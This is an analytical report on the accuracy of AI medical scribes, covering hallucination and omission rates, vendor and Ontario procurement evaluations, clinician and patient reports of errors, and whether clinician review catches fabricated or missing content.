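A rate per sentence looks much lower than a rate per note. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had 50 doctors label 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of these sentences, and 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained information missing from the notes. Most of the researchers work for Tortus AI, a scribe vendor.

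If a note has $n$ sentences and each has an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that the note has at least one is

$$1-(1-0.0147)^n$$

which is 14% for ten sentences, 26% for twenty and 36% for thirty. Hallucinations probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower these figures. The calculation doesn't reconcile the study with the one by Fox and colleagues, who counted other kinds of error and used different reviewers. It does show that a sentence rate below 2% is compatible with errors in a large share of notes.

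Other vendor figures depend just as much on what the vendor counts. Fox and colleagues describe one company's claim that its scribe captured 90.2% of the relevant information. The company counted only major or critical gaps as missing. Another vendor reports that an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of its notes, while clinicians working without one found errors in 6.2%.

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, tested AI scribes by sending two simulated consultations to companies that wanted to sell them to doctors. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), 9 of the 20 approved products fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy or a finding of "no masses". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.

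These results may make the products look better than they are. The companies generated and submitted the notes themselves, so they could have run each recording several times and picked the best result. Accuracy counted for only 4% of the score that decided which companies won approval, with no minimum mark.

### What doctors and patients report

Doctors who use AI scribes report errors but generally like the tools. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that assigned 238 American physicians to DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual way of working. Nabla reduced the time spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX made no significant difference.

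In a trial of DAX and Nabla, physicians rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies on a five-point scale. The averages were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which the researchers describe as "occasionally". The trial recorded one mild adverse event. The ratings include only errors that physicians noticed, not fabrications they read and approved, so a low rating could mean either that the notes were accurate or that physicians checked them poorly.

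*Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, has the same limitation. Of about 140 who used a scribe, 32% reported that errors occurred often or always, including 14% who reported errors with significant to critical implications. Still, 55% rated the scribe's notes better than their standard ones.

Quality ratings can also miss errors in individual statements, because a fluent, well-organised note can get a high total despite containing an invented fact. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, each with one by a clinician and one by an ambient scribe. The scribe's notes scored higher overall (37.1 out of 40, compared with 34.6), chiefly because they were better organised and more thorough, but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 out of 5, compared with 4.83).

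Patients sometimes find errors after a clinician has approved the note. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), from the patient watchdog Healthwatch England, draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories that people chose to submit. Multiple patients had noticed errors that a health professional had missed. One of them, a healthcare worker, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected. In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if professionals clearly committed to checking the content.

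The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* gives more of the watchdog's cases. One patient's result was "null demyelination", meaning no sign of one kind of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", which left the patient with a diagnosis of demyelination. No confidence mark could have shown this omission. Another scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The Prozac instruction was a fabrication, although the article describes the errors as real sentences that came out slightly wrong.

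The stories show that errors get past clinicians, but not how often, since people who found an error had more reason to write in and patients who never read their notes couldn't report errors in them. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make records more or less accurate than clinicians' own notes.

### Whether clinicians check the notes

Most of the safeguards depend on the clinician. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, and Fox and colleagues point out that this classification depends on that review. Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical safety officer at the scribe company Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically. Heidi has a commercial interest in placing the responsibility on its customers.

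Requiring clinicians to review AI output does not guarantee that they catch its errors. Fortune (2025) reported on a patient in England whose record contained a false diagnosis from an AI tool. A clinician must review the output of such tools before anyone acts on it or adds it to the record, but the medical practice appears not to have dealt with the errors first.

Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the scribe software that they had checked the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that vendors add this step, and Supply Ontario agreed to look into whether it was feasible. But a confirmation applies to the whole note, so it doesn't show whether a doctor compared every drug with the transcript or only glanced at the first line.

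There seems to be no published field data on whether clinicians check marked passages more carefully than unmarked ones. The nearest evidence is a study of 710 emergency visits, cited in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, that compared Abridge's scribe with human scribes. When physicians used the software, they added significantly more text of their own and spent more time in the notes. They may have been correcting errors, filling gaps or adding their own reasoning, but the amount of text does not show which.

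A second model could do some of the checking. Fox and colleagues summarise tests in which language models compared notes with transcripts. The models distinguished notes with added or altered content from clean ones with scores of 0.79 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing content. These tests used notes with known errors and did not measure whether a clinician would act on the warning.

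Audits can't fill this gap because they measure different stages of the process. Fox and colleagues and the Ontario evaluators examined drafts that no clinician had edited or signed, whereas the patients' stories concern errors that remained afterwards. Let $f$ be the share of errors in a draft that carry a flag, $c_1$ the share of flagged errors that clinicians correct, and $c_0$ the share of unflagged errors they correct. The share that survives into the signed note is

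$$s=1-f\,c_1-(1-f)\,c_0$$

Suppose clinicians using a tool without flags correct 70% of its errors, so 30% remain. Suppose a second tool flags half of its errors, and clinicians correct 90% of the flagged errors but only 50% of the others, so 30% again remain. An audit of the signed notes would find no difference between the tools, although clinicians using the second would miss 50% of unflagged errors instead of 30%.

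Comparing drafts with signed notes would give $s$. Calculating $c_1$ and $c_0$ also requires a record of which passages were flagged when the clinician read them, and none of these audits has one.
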